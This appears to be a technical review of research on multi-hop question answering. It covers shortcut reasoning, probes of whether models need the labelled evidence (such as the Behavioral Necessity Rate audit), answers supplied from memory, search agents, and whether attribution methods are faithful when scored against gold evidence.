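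For supporting facts, the more informative experiment was training XLNet on the split contexts. It reached 91.2 F1 on supporting paragraphs and 75.7 on supporting sentences. With the full context, the ordinary XLNet scored 83.9 on sentences and the recurrent baseline scored 76.2. So a model that never had both gold paragraphs in one context identified the gold sentences about as well as a baseline that had both. A sentence F1 in the seventies is therefore no evidence that a model connected the facts, and one in the eighties is weak evidence.

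The probe doesn't show how a model reached an answer with the full context. XLNet might use the year 1947 to find India when it has both facts, but choose the only country available when the Cold War fact is missing. The probe would still attribute its full-context answer to disconnected reasoning. But the 17.5 points may also include answers reached without properly combining the facts, since Trivedi and colleagues present disconnected reasoning as just one way of failing to do so.

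### Can the model tell when a fact is missing?

A model that finds each fact separately behaves the same way whether or not the other fact is there. Trivedi and colleagues used this to build a harder version of HotpotQA that pairs each question with three contexts. Two of the contexts lack one gold paragraph each. The third has both gold paragraphs but lacks a randomly chosen distractor, so that all three are equally long. Besides answering the question, the model must label each context as sufficient or insufficient. It gets credit for its answer only if all three labels are right, so a model that calls every context sufficient scores zero.

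Suppose the Cold War fact is missing. The shortcut model still picks the India fact, and for its second fact it picks the next best match, a fact about a different war that began in 1950. Because it has two plausible facts, it classifies the context as sufficient. A model that compares the dates would detect that the war's 1950 start doesn't match the 1947 date in the India fact.

A model could still do well without combining facts, by checking for each gold paragraph separately. The researchers built a probe for this too, adding a context with neither gold paragraph, and trained XLNet on it. Without connecting any facts, XLNet could get 40.7 F1 on answers in the new version, against 59.8 in the original. This is a substantial improvement, but the score is still high for a model using shortcuts. Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs were less effective. On answers and supporting sentences together,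 disconnected reasoning could reach 47 F1 with the fake paragraphs, 36 with the sufficiency test, and 33 with both.

Models also scored lower on the new version itself, but this could be because it requires three correct outputs instead of one. To test this, the researchers made three copies of each question, removed a random distractor from each copy, and required correct output on all three. Scores hardly changed, so requiring three correct outputs didn't cause the drop on its own.

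Some contexts labelled insufficient might have been sufficient. Crowd workers checked 115 questions and found two where a randomly chosen distractor could replace a gold paragraph. One question is whether Greg Costikyan, a game designer, had the same profession as John Dolmayan, and a distractor about the band System of a Down lists Dolmayan as the band's drummer. The researchers estimated that such cases would lower a person's exact match score by about 6 points, while the models' scores fell by about 18. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large.

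*FactCG* (2025) applies a similar test to newer models that judge whether a document supports a claim. It uses claims that need at least two sentences of evidence, and removes enough sentences to break every labelled set. A correct verdict counts as connected if the model reverses it after the removal. Of the correct verdicts, 45% to 54% were connected for the paper's own models, and 34% to 38% for the MiniCheck models. The model that scored 54% made no more connected verdicts than the MiniCheck model built on the same base. Its percentage was higher only because it accepted fewer true claims.

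Trivedi and colleagues caution that a model may have learned some of the supporting facts in training, which matters more now than it did in 2020. If it learned that the Cold War began in 1947, it can connect that date with the sentence about India even when the text no longer includes the Cold War fact. Their probe then penalises the model as if it had taken a shortcut, although it combined two facts, one of them from memory. The researchers expect the sufficiency test to reduce this problem because a model that connects facts should be better at detecting when one is missing. That works only if the model judges the given text without relying on what it learned in training.

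One way to separate these cases is to test whether the model can recall the fact without documents. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) describes an experiment that removes the document for the first hop and also asks the model the first-hop question without any documents. When models couldn't answer that question, removing the document generally lowered their accuracy on two-hop questions, but it raised the accuracy of fine-tuned models on four-hop questions. Memory of the missing fact can't explain that increase.

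### An answer and an explanation from separate outputs

Even a model that connects its supporting facts might not use them to answer. As Fu and colleagues noted, many systems of the time produced the answer and the supporting facts with separate components, or heads, on top of a shared network. Training reduced the sum of the heads' errors against the gold labels, so each head could improve even if the answer and the named facts didn't agree.

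Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, read through the outputs of two such systems. They found silent facts, which are sentences that a system took its answer from but left out of its explanation, and unused facts, which are sentences that it included in the explanation although they had no relation to the answer. One output had both problems. Its answer was right, but the explanation omitted the sentence containing that answer. The explanation still got an F1 of 0.5 because one of its two sentences was gold.

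The gold labels also mark only the facts that support the right answer. If a system gives a wrong answer and lists exactly the sentences that led to that answer, the explanation can score zero, even though it would help a user spot the mistake.

Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that don't need gold labels. For the fact-removal score, they delete up to k of the facts the model named, starting with those it rated most relevant, and record the share of answers that change. They then do the same with facts the model didn't name. The score is the first share divided by one plus the second. For their baseline with k = 4, the shares were 77.1% and 16.4%, which gives 0.771 / 1.164, or 66.2%. The answer-location score is the share of answers that lie inside the named facts, divided by one plus the share that lie outside.

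They also tried to tie the answer to the explanation. Their "Select & Forget" system selects its supporting facts first, then sets its internal representation of every other fact to zero before the answer head runs. A different approach kept the two heads but added a training penalty for mismatched outputs, such as a wrong answer paired with the gold explanation. All figures in the table are percentages.

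| System | Answer F1 | Support F1 | Fact removal (k = 4) | Answer location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 63.8 | 79.3 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Two heads with penalty | 63.6 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 67.9 |
| Select & Forget | 60.0 | 80.1 | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| Select & Forget with penalty | 60.6 | 77.5 | 76.6 | 75.6 |

Adding the penalty to the two-headed system lowered its agreement with the human labels by almost four points but raised both of the new scores by about seven. A leaderboard based on support F1 would therefore have ranked the system without the penalty higher, even though its answers depended less on the facts it named.

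However, the new scores don't show that a model combined its facts. Deleting up to four named facts often removes the whole explanation, including the sentence that contains the answer. A system that copies its answers from the text then has to change its answer, even if it never used the other sentences. On the bonobo question, a system could find the only animal, list the reserve separately, and do well on both scores.

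In Select & Forget, too, unselected text can affect the answer. The system reads the whole context before it discards anything, so its representation of a selected sentence may include information from other sentences. Deleting facts it hadn't selected changed 13.9% of its answers, though some of those answers may have changed because the system selected different facts from the shorter context.

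In a user study, 40 people each judged whether 25 answers were right, using explanations from one of three systems or from the human labels. The share of correct judgments was 10.8% higher for the system with the penalty, and 9.2% higher for Select & Forget, than for the ordinary two-headed system. People also accepted fewer wrong answers from those two systems. Each new score ranked the systems in the same order as how rarely people accepted their wrong answers, but joint F1 didn't. With so few systems, some matches would happen by chance. The study measured how well explanations help people judge answers, and an explanation can do that without showing what the model used.

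### Writing the facts before the answer

In *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) dropped the separate heads. Their system, Path-FiD, writes the title of the first passage and pointers to its supporting sentences, then does the same for the second passage, and finally writes the answer. Each new word depends partly on the words already written, so the named facts can influence the answer. Path-FiD got 65.8% of answers exactly right, compared with 64.4% for a model that wrote only the answer.

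Yavuz and colleagues describe Path-FiD's answers as faithfully grounded in the facts it generates, and report that 90.3% of the answers appear in those facts. But this only measures whether the answer can be found in the named sentences. The model that wrote only answers named no facts, yet 90.8% of its answers appeared in the gold sentences, compared with 92.1% for Path-FiD, so a model can reach a similar figure without following a path of facts. Path-FiD can also consult every passage while it writes the answer, so its answer need not depend on the facts it named. Yavuz and colleagues concede that their evidence is "still quite implicit" about how the model makes its predictions.

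Path-FiD's training records suggest that the answer may also help the model learn which sentences are evidence. The model learned to predict the supporting sentences in the second passage earlier than those in the first, although it was better at naming the first passage itself. The researchers think this is because the second passage usually contains the answer, which gives the model stronger feedback about which sentences matter there. Changing the pointers before the model writes its answer would test more directly whether the answer depends on them.

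### Asking about each step

Researchers can also check whether a model went through the intended steps by asking it about them. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer …?*, used a program to split bridge questions from HotpotQA into two simpler questions each, and had people check 1,000 of the results. One of the original questions was what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days* and the answer is 1999. A model got the year right, but when asked for the film it answered *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film described in the distractors. It had probably found the year by looking for the band's name.

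Three leading systems of the time failed at least one sub-question for 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they had answered correctly. Those figures count only exact matches as correct. Under a looser rule that accepts answers such as "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013", the failure rates were 38% to 49%.

Some of these failures come from the wording of the sub-questions. The second sub-question names the bridge and has the same answer as the original question, so it should be easier for a model using a shortcut. Yet under exact matching, one system, DFGN, got it wrong for 30% of the original questions it had answered correctly. A wrong answer to the first sub-question and a right answer to the second is better evidence that a model skipped the bridge. Under the looser rule, this happened for 22% to 25% of correctly answered questions in all three systems.

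Newer models can also be better at identifying evidence than at answering the sub-questions it supports. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) gave nine models the sub-questions and paragraphs for questions from the MuSiQue dataset. The models had to answer each sub-question, identify the paragraph that supports the answer, and list which sub-questions depend on others. GPT-5, from 2025, had an F1 of 0.853 for evidence but 0.468 for answers. Among three sizes of Qwen3, evidence scores rose with size from 0.706 to 0.795, while answer scores fell from 0.504 to 0.419. The answer score depends on words shared with the reference answer, so it may understate the performance of models that phrase their answers differently. Liu and colleagues also distinguish these outputs from a model's hidden reasoning, so a correct list of steps doesn't show that the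 model followed them.

A model may also know the steps but fail to combine them. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed up to 18% of the time on two-hop questions even though they had answered both sub-questions correctly.

### Making the named facts part of the route

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, tried to train a model to rely on complete evidence. They made contexts that contain the answer but not enough support for it, such as the answer's sentence alone or one gold paragraph beside an irrelevant one. They also built contexts with all the evidence, using the model's own confidence instead of HotpotQA's sentence labels. They started with the sentence that contains the answer and, for at most five rounds, added the sentence whose presence most raised the model's confidence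 and whose absence most lowered it.

The model then learned to answer from the complete contexts. For the incomplete ones, the researchers trained an extra component to guess the answer, and trained the main component to predict something different. Given one paragraph at a time, the resulting model scored 32.6 F1, while an ordinary single-paragraph model scored 68.7. So the training had made it much less likely to answer correctly from partial evidence. Given pairs of paragraphs, it scored 68.1 and the ordinary model scored 62.0, and the gap was larger on questions that the ordinary model couldn't answer from one paragraph. Part of that gain may come from being trained on pairs, which the ordinary model was not.

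The sentences chosen by confidence also allow a rare comparison between human labels and text that affects a model. They included 86.6% of the labelled sentences, but about two in five of the chosen sentences had no label. When Lee and colleagues ran the same procedure on the single-paragraph model, it recovered only 63.7% of the labelled sentences. The labels were the same, so the difference came from how the researchers had trained the models. These figures probably overstate the agreement between the labels and the text that affects the models, because the procedure always begins with the sentence containing the answer, which annotators will usually have marked.

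A support prediction contributes to the answer only if changing the prediction can change the answer. The most direct way to ensure this is to pass only the selected sentences to a separate component that reads them from scratch and can't access the rest of the context. This would close the gap in Select & Forget. Researchers could then edit a selected sentence and check whether the answer changes. If they changed the date of the Cold War to the year another country in the selected text became independent, a model that used the date should change its answer to that country.

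This design still wouldn't force the model to combine its facts. It could select the reserve's paragraph by name and the bonobo's paragraph because it is about an animal, then read "pygmy chimpanzee" from the second without using the first. To prevent this, each selected fact has to affect either the answer or what the model selects next. For example, the model could have to choose the second paragraph using only what it found in the first, so that it must identify the bonobo before looking up its former name. Even then, it might identify the bonobo from what it learned in training rather than from the first paragraph.

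## Do current language models depend on the labelled evidence?

Current language models have memorised far more than the models of 2018 to 2022, so they have more ways to answer without a labelled passage. In September 2026, Tao and colleagues measured how often DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max need the evidence that multi-hop datasets label as necessary. For most of the questions the models answered correctly, removing any one piece of the labelled evidence still left the answer correct.

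### How the audit measures dependence

The audit's measure is the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR). Among questions that a model answers correctly with the full context, it is the average share of labelled evidence items whose removal prevents the correct answer:

BNR = (1 / |I⁺|) × Σᵢ [ (1 / |Hᵢ|) × Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ) ]

I⁺ is the set of questions the model answers correctly with the full context, and Hᵢ is the set of labelled evidence items for question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without item h, and 0 if it doesn't.

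Suppose a model answers two questions correctly with the full context. The bonobo question has two items, and the model fails without the bonobo paragraph but succeeds without the one on the reserve, so this question scores 1/2. The other question has three items, and the model fails when one particular item is removed but not when either of the others is, so it scores 1/3. The BNR is the average of 1/2 and 1/3, or about 42%. Pooling the five deletions would give 2/5, or 40%, because the three-item question would count for more. Questions that the model gets wrong with the full context are excluded, so a model can't raise its BNR simply by failing more often.

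Tao and colleagues test each question under three conditions. In the full condition, the model gets the whole context. In the drop-one condition, they remove one labelled item. For MuSiQue, this is a whole gold paragraph. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, it is only the labelled sentences from one article, so the rest of the paragraph stays. In the control condition, they remove a similar amount of text from outside the gold evidence. If models failed just because the context was shorter or had a gap, they would fail in the control condition too.

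The control is imperfect because gold paragraphs tend to share more words with the question than background text does, so removing one also makes the context look less relevant. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses only surface features such as word overlap and length. It distinguished intact MuSiQue contexts from paired versions missing a hop with a score of 0.922, where 0.5 is chance. A language model could react to these surface differences as well as to the missing fact. That would make the BNR too high, so it can't explain a low BNR.

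### Results on existing datasets

The audit covered 790 MuSiQue questions and 300 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models. The accuracy columns include every question, while the BNR includes only those answered correctly with the full context.

| Dataset | BNR | Full | Control | One item removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
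| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |

The labelled evidence matters, since removing it lowered accuracy by 12 to 22 points and removing other text made almost no difference. But most correct answers stayed correct without the labelled evidence. The three models had similar BNRs on HotpotQA, between 15.6% and 17.2%.

Every HotpotQA question has two gold paragraphs. A question scores 1 if the model needs the labelled sentences from both paragraphs, and 1/2 if it needs those from only one. The average of 16.6% therefore means that the model needed both sets for at most 16.6% of the questions it answered correctly, and at least one set for at most 33.2%. For at least two thirds of the correctly answered questions, the model could lose either set and still answer correctly.

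Some of the failures are also noise, because most of these figures come from a single run per condition. On MuSiQue, 2% to 3% of the answers that were right with the full context became wrong when only background text was removed. A similar share of the failures after gold deletions is probably unrelated to the missing evidence.

The lowest BNRs, 6.6% to 8.1%, come from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions each link to several Wikipedia articles. The models answered 97.5% to 98.8% of 81 selected questions correctly. These results are the weakest evidence about human labels, because FRAMES has no labelled hops. Tao and colleagues had a language model propose the chain and quote a passage for each step. The contexts also contain long stretches of each article. The researchers deleted other places where the same two names occur together, but the text may still state the fact in different words.

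Tao and colleagues caution that the BNR measures whether a correct answer survives a deletion, not whether the model used the deleted evidence when it was there. In an earlier study, *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had people check the steps that six reasoning models wrote out, and kept 1,080 responses for analysis. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most of the models took exactly the intended steps in about 80% of their responses, and correct answers came almost entirely from those responses. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception on MuSiQue, where it often reached the right answer through imperfect steps. These models are older than the three that Tao and colleagues tested, and a written step may not reflect the computation behind it. Still, a model can use the labelled evidence when the text includes it and also be able to reach the answer another way when the text doesn't.

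### The answer's passage and the earlier hop

Removing the passage that contains the answer is a different test from removing the one that leads to it. Without the bonobo paragraph, a model has to supply "pygmy chimpanzee" from somewhere else. If the reserve's paragraph is removed instead, the answer is still in the context and the model only has to choose it. *Verification Without Sufficiency* found that only one gold paragraph contains the answer in most HotpotQA questions, so the two deletions are usually different tests.

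Tao and colleagues don't report the BNR separately for the two kinds of deletion, but the limits above still apply to each. Even if removing the earlier hop had never changed an answer on HotpotQA, removing the labelled sentences from the other paragraph would have changed the answer only a third of the time.

One of their smaller experiments allows a rough estimate of how often the models needed the earlier hops. They rewrote the evidence for 73 MuSiQue questions around invented names, which no model could remember or guess, and the average BNR rose from 23.3% to 57.9%. If removing the passage with the invented answer always made the model fail, that alone would produce a BNR of about 41%, given how many hops these questions have. The remaining 17 points would mean that removing an earlier hop prevented the right answer only about 29% of the time. On this estimate, the models could usually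 pick out the answer without relying on memory, even when a step leading to it was missing. The estimate ignores the few questions the models got wrong with the full context, and the rewriting split some facts into two statements, which may have made the questions harder to answer by a shortcut.

Barati and colleagues propose testing a model with both gold paragraphs, with only the bridge paragraph, with only the answer's paragraph, and with neither. The "chain gain" is the model's score with both, minus the best of the other three scores. On the bonobo question, the gain is 1 if the model succeeds only with both paragraphs, and 0 if it also succeeds with the bonobo paragraph alone. The separate scores are more informative than the gain, because they show which paragraph the model didn't need. Barati and colleagues note that a positive gain doesn't prove that the model's internal reasoning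 followed the chain.

### Three ways past the labelled chain

Tao and colleagues describe three ways a model can keep its answer after a deletion: it can remember the answer, find unlabelled evidence, or follow a surface cue. The BNR counts all three the same way, but other tests can help distinguish them.

A model that remembers the whole answer will give it without any passages. A model that uses unlabelled evidence will fail without passages, and deleting the other text that states the same fact will also make it fail. A model that uses a surface cue can answer correctly even when the remaining text doesn't support the answer, for example by picking the only animal in the context, but adding a second plausible candidate should mislead it.

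Unlabelled passages probably explain few of the survivals on HotpotQA, since Thakur and colleagues found relevant ones for only a small share of its questions. Unlabelled sentences within the gold paragraphs may explain more, because the audit left them in place. This could partly explain why HotpotQA's BNR is lower than MuSiQue's, since the audit removed whole paragraphs from MuSiQue.

Long documents are more likely to contain the same information twice. In a separate experiment on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, Tao and colleagues removed a random 20% of the context in each of three runs, choosing different stretches each time. If each answer depended on one short passage, that passage would survive all three deletions with probability 0.8³, or 51%. Guessing among the four options whenever the passage was missing would raise the expected share of answers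 that stayed correct to about 61%. The actual share, among initially correct answers, was 75% to 82%. The difference could come from redundancy in the text or from memory. This robustness doesn't extend to all long-document tasks, since the same deletions lowered scores by 17 to 22 points on Loong, another long-document benchmark.

The evidence for surface cues is stronger. Min and colleagues found many one-paragraph shortcuts in HotpotQA, and current models are given the same questions and paragraphs. When Tao and colleagues audited a version of HotpotQA with complete false chains added, the average BNR was 48.9%, although the models still answered 87.8% of the questions correctly with the full context. The samples differ, so the gap between 16.6% and 48.9% isn't an exact measure of how much cues contribute. The gap also doesn't rule out memory, since a convincing alternative in the text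 might override a remembered answer.

### Answers from memory

The most direct test of memory is to give a model the question without any passages, known as a closed-book test. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026) reports this test for Gemini 3 Flash, and *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) reports it for two OpenAI models. Both used a standard sample of 1,000 questions per dataset. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

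| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 29.4 | 23.1 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5 | 39.6 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | not tested | not tested | 25.0 |

Jenkins and colleagues attribute the high HotpotQA score to the dataset's wide circulation and its reliance on general Wikipedia knowledge. MuSiQue is harder to answer from memory, but GPT-5 answered almost twice as many of its questions correctly as GPT-4o mini. The labels are the same for both models, so a gold paragraph can be necessary for one and unnecessary for the other. Tao and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The strongest current models could have an even lower BNR if they remember more, but this is a guess that has not been measured.

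Newer models don't always answer more questions from memory. Han and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model from 2026, answered only 3.5% of their MuSiQue questions without passages, even though they accepted any response that contained the reference answer. They used a filtered set of a few hundred questions, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, but it shows that the share answered from memory depends heavily on the model.

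Memory of whole answers can't account for all the correct answers that survived deletion in the audit. The models answered about 81% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with the full context. If they could recall as many answers as Gemini 3 Flash, memory would cover about half of those correct answers, yet 83% of them survived the average deletion. On MuSiQue, the same calculation gives about 20% from memory, while 73% survived. The comparison is rough because the models differ and exact matching is stricter than the language model that graded the audit's answers, but the gaps are too large for these differences to explain fully.

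However, as Trivedi and colleagues cautioned about their own probe, a model that loses one passage can still answer by recalling only the missing fact. On the bonobo question, that fact could be which animal the Lomako reserve protects. Kim and colleagues saw something like this in GPT-5, which often named a bridge entity in its search queries before any retrieved passage had mentioned it.

Models recall single facts much more easily than complete chains. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-step questions and on each step separately, without documents and with four answer options. GPT-5.4 got 85% to 87% of the first three steps right and 66% of the last, but only 49% of the complete questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 87% to 91% of the first three steps right, 68% of the last and 55% of the complete questions. When the models could write out their reasoning first,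 their scores on the complete questions rose to 71% and 73%. Guessing inflates all of these figures, and each separate step came with the answers to earlier ones. Even so, the results suggest that models can fill in one missing fact from memory much more easily than they can answer a whole question without documents.

### Search agents and remembered answers

The same problem affects agents that look for their own evidence. BrowseComp is a set of questions used to measure how well agents find obscure facts on the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, without any tools, correctly answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts. So a correct answer from an agent with search tools may not depend on anything it found.

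The researchers also traced where the agents' search queries came from. For each model they examined, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, evidence from that document appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The researchers conclude that agents often use search to check their own guesses. But guessing and then checking is a sensible way to search, so the source of the queries is weak evidence by itself.

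Their new benchmark tests this more directly, with 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the 90 days before it was built. All eleven models scored below 2% without tools. With search, they averaged between 28% and 43% over four attempts, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's. The models therefore probably scored lower because they could not rely on memory. The benchmark won't keep this advantage, since later models may learn these facts in training.

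### When models follow the text

A model that can answer from memory may still follow the text it is given. *LiveBrowseComp* removed all the answer-supporting documents from a search collection but left misleading ones in. Six models then did worse than they had with no tools, and their average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. Agents that relied firmly on memory would have kept their remembered answers, so the remaining documents must have led the models to abandon them. In a milder example from Jenkins and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash exactly matched 39.6% of 2WikiMultiHopQA answers without passages, but only 36.1% with passages from a single search.

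Smaller models depend on the text even more. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two-hop MuSiQue questions. Without documents, accuracy was close to zero and most of the models answered "Unanswerable". With documents, accuracy varied with the position of the gold evidence. Ministral-8B got 29.7% right when both gold documents were near the beginning of the context and 18.7% when they were in the middle. A remembered answer shouldn't depend on where a document is, so at least some of the correct answers came from the text.

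The replies of "Unanswerable" also point to a weakness in the audit. Tao and colleagues told their models to give only the answer, and didn't offer the option of declining. A model that has lost a passage will then make its best guess, which is right about half the time when the question asks which of two people was born first. If the model could say that the evidence was missing, more deletions would count as preventing the answer, so the BNR depends partly on the instructions.

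A November 2026 experiment in Wang and Song's *When the Text Is Silent* shows how much instructions can matter. Wang and Song gave three models short texts about people who shared names with 995 public figures. The models had to label each person's occupation, age group and country using only the text, or answer that they couldn't tell. Some texts contradicted facts about the public figure, for instance by describing a plumber in Winnipeg. Others left those facts out and mentioned only something like joining a choir.

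When the text contradicted the label a model had memorized, no model gave the memorized label under the standard instructions. When the text didn't give the person's occupation, age group or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash still never filled them in. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17.0% of cases, age group in 14.9% and country in 6.8%, but never filled in these details for invented names. The text supported none of these labels, but 98.6% were true of the famous person, so checking only whether they were correct would have missed almost all of them.

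A promised bonus for specific labels raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rate for occupations to 29.3%, and a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a famous name reduced it to zero. These tests used short texts and gave an explicit option to decline, so the rates don't carry over to multi-hop questions. Models can also override longer texts. Jenkins and colleagues reviewed 50 wrong answers from their MuSiQue system and found that one recurring cause of error was relying on the model's own knowledge over the evidence it had retrieved.

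Removing a passage can leave the text without the information needed to answer, and Wang and Song saw a model turn to memory in that condition. A different test would keep the passage but change what it states. If the bonobo paragraph gave a made-up former name, a model might repeat that name, even though it would have answered "pygmy chimpanzee" without the paragraph.

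## What does agreement with gold evidence show about an attribution method?

Developers of an attribution method can't check it by looking up which text a model used. Many instead run it on questions from datasets such as HotpotQA, which come with labelled ("gold") evidence, and count how often the method highlights that evidence. They reason that answers depend on the gold evidence, so a method that highlights it finds what answers depend on.

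The argument uses "rests on" in two senses. The labels record what supports the correct answer, but the conclusion is about what a particular model used to produce its answer. The argument therefore works only if the model used the gold evidence. That assumption needs its own evidence, especially since current models often give the right answer when one of the labelled passages is missing.

ARC-JSD, a method from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, shows where the premise comes in. It deletes one sentence of the context at a time and measures how much the model's predictions change at each word of its original answer. For a sentence cᵢ in context C, a question Q and answer words r₁, r₂ and so on, the score is

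JSD(cᵢ) = Σⱼ JSD( P(rⱼ | C, Q) ‖ P(rⱼ | C without cᵢ, Q) )

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and rises towards a fixed limit as they become more different. The method's top-ranked sentence is the one with the highest total.

Li and colleagues contrast methods for finding the cause of an answer, such as their ARC-JSD, with methods that only test whether a passage supports the answer. Yet their main accuracy figure is the share of questions for which the method's top-ranked sentence is a gold sentence. On this measure, ARC-JSD beat earlier methods by about 10.7% on average across three datasets and four small models from 2024.

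The top sentence is by definition the one whose deletion changes the model's predictions most. If it isn't a gold sentence, the model was more sensitive to other text, and the method was still right about the effect of deleting it. The score for this kind of method therefore depends as much on the model as on the method. Li and colleagues also report that deleting the top sentence lowers the probability of the answer most, which is closer to what they set out to find.

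### What a match or a mismatch leaves open

Suppose that a method highlights one piece of evidence for each question, and that the model used one piece. There are five possible cases.

| Method highlights | Model used | Method against label | Method faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence | Gold evidence | Match | Yes |
| Gold evidence | Other text | Match | No |
| Other text | The same other text | Mismatch | Yes |
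| Other text | Gold evidence | Mismatch | No |
| Other text | Different other text | Mismatch | No |

A developer with gold labels can see only the first and third columns. Suppose a method highlights the bonobo paragraph and leaves out the one on the reserve. If the model found its answer by looking for the only animal, the method is right, because the model itself departed from the label. If the model followed the reserve to the bonobo, the method missed half of the evidence the model used. The highlights, the label and the score are the same in both cases.

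Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, make this argument about attribution in general. To show that models can behave differently from people, they trained a BERT model on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, and then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original choice for 64.0% of the examples. A person would hardly ever mark evidence without reading the question, so a faithful account of this model might look absurd to an annotator. The experiment shows that the match between human and model reasoning needs testing, although, like the deletion tests, it doesn't rule out that the model used the question when it was there.

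Many attribution methods don't use human labels. Ju and colleagues accept that when such a method still highlights what people marked, the agreement plausibly comes from the model's own reasoning. This is a good argument if nothing else could explain the agreement, but on multi-hop datasets there are often other explanations.

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026), an audit of scoring methods, ranked the ten paragraphs for each HotpotQA question by word overlap. A gold paragraph ranked first for 95.9% of questions, compared with 20.1% for a random choice. Finding one of two gold paragraphs is easier than finding every gold sentence, but the word-overlap ranking used no information about how any model answered.

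Researchers who trace answers back to training data have met the same problem. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *DATE-LM* that earlier tests favoured lexical overlap, because the training examples labelled as evidence for a fact tend to repeat its wording. They paraphrased the data to break this overlap and compared attribution methods with plain text search, which doesn't measure influence. The same comparison would help on HotpotQA, because a method that beats word overlap by a few points gives much weaker evidence about the model than its raw score suggests.

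### How much agreement with the model a score allows

A short calculation shows how far a score against gold can mislead. The derivation is this text's own, not a published result.

As in the table, assume one piece of gold evidence, one highlighted piece and one used piece per question. The method matches the label on a share a of the questions, and the model's used evidence matches it on a share p. Let x be the share where both match the label, so that the method and the model agree. Where only one of them matches the label, they disagree. On the remaining share, 1 − a − p + x, neither matches, and they may have landed on the same unlabelled text or on different text. Agreement is therefore at least x and at most x + (1 − a − p + x). Since x is at least a + p − 1 and at most the smaller of a and p, the limits are

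a + p − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − p|

If a + p is below 1, the lower limit is 0.

If an attribution method matches the gold evidence on 90% of questions (a = 0.9) and the model used the gold evidence on 30% (p = 0.3), the method identifies what the model used on between 20% and 40% of questions. A perfectly faithful method would score only 0.3 against gold and would rank far below the first method on a leaderboard. But a low score doesn't prove that a method is faithful. If p is still 0.3, a method that scores 0.3 could agree with the model on every question or on none.

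If the model used the gold evidence on 95% of questions, the method that scores 0.9 would correctly identify the model's evidence on 85% to 95% of them. More generally, the limits imply that a method's faithfulness is within 1 − a of p, where a is its score against gold and p is the share of questions on which the model used the gold evidence. As a approaches 1, faithfulness approaches p. A developer can raise a by improving the method, but p depends on the model and the questions.

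The 16.6% BNR that Tao and colleagues measured on HotpotQA is not an estimate of p. It leaves out evidence that a model used but could do without, so p could be much higher. p could also be lower, because a model that needs a gold sentence may use unlabelled text as well, and then the evidence it used doesn't exactly match the label. A low BNR removes a reason to assume that p is near 1 but doesn't show that p is small. The limits also apply only to exact matches. Most published scores give partial credit for overlapping sets of sentences, which makes them harder to translate into agreement with the model.

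### Who grades against gold evidence

Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and sorted 300 metrics into seven dimensions. They recommend comparing a model's citations with gold evidence where a dataset provides it, and otherwise testing whether the sources support the text. Both are sensible ways to assess support. But none of the seven dimensions covers whether the cited text influenced the output, so a researcher could follow these guidelines in full without testing for that influence.

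Some work graded against gold evidence makes no claim about the model's reasoning. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) define their task as finding the sentences that fully support an answer. They gave Llama 70B sentences from linked Wikipedia articles, had it write a question and answer that those sentences support, and used the sentences as labels to train a much smaller model. On HotpotQA, the small model's support F1 was 78.2 with these labels and 86.1 with human labels. Llama 70B scored 52.5 without training for the task.

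This tool receives the question, the answer and the context, but nothing about the model that gave the answer. If one model recalled "pygmy chimpanzee" from memory and another derived it from both paragraphs, the tool would highlight the same sentences for both. So it can't distinguish faithful from unfaithful citations, however high its F1. F1 against gold is still a reasonable measure for the tool's stated purpose.

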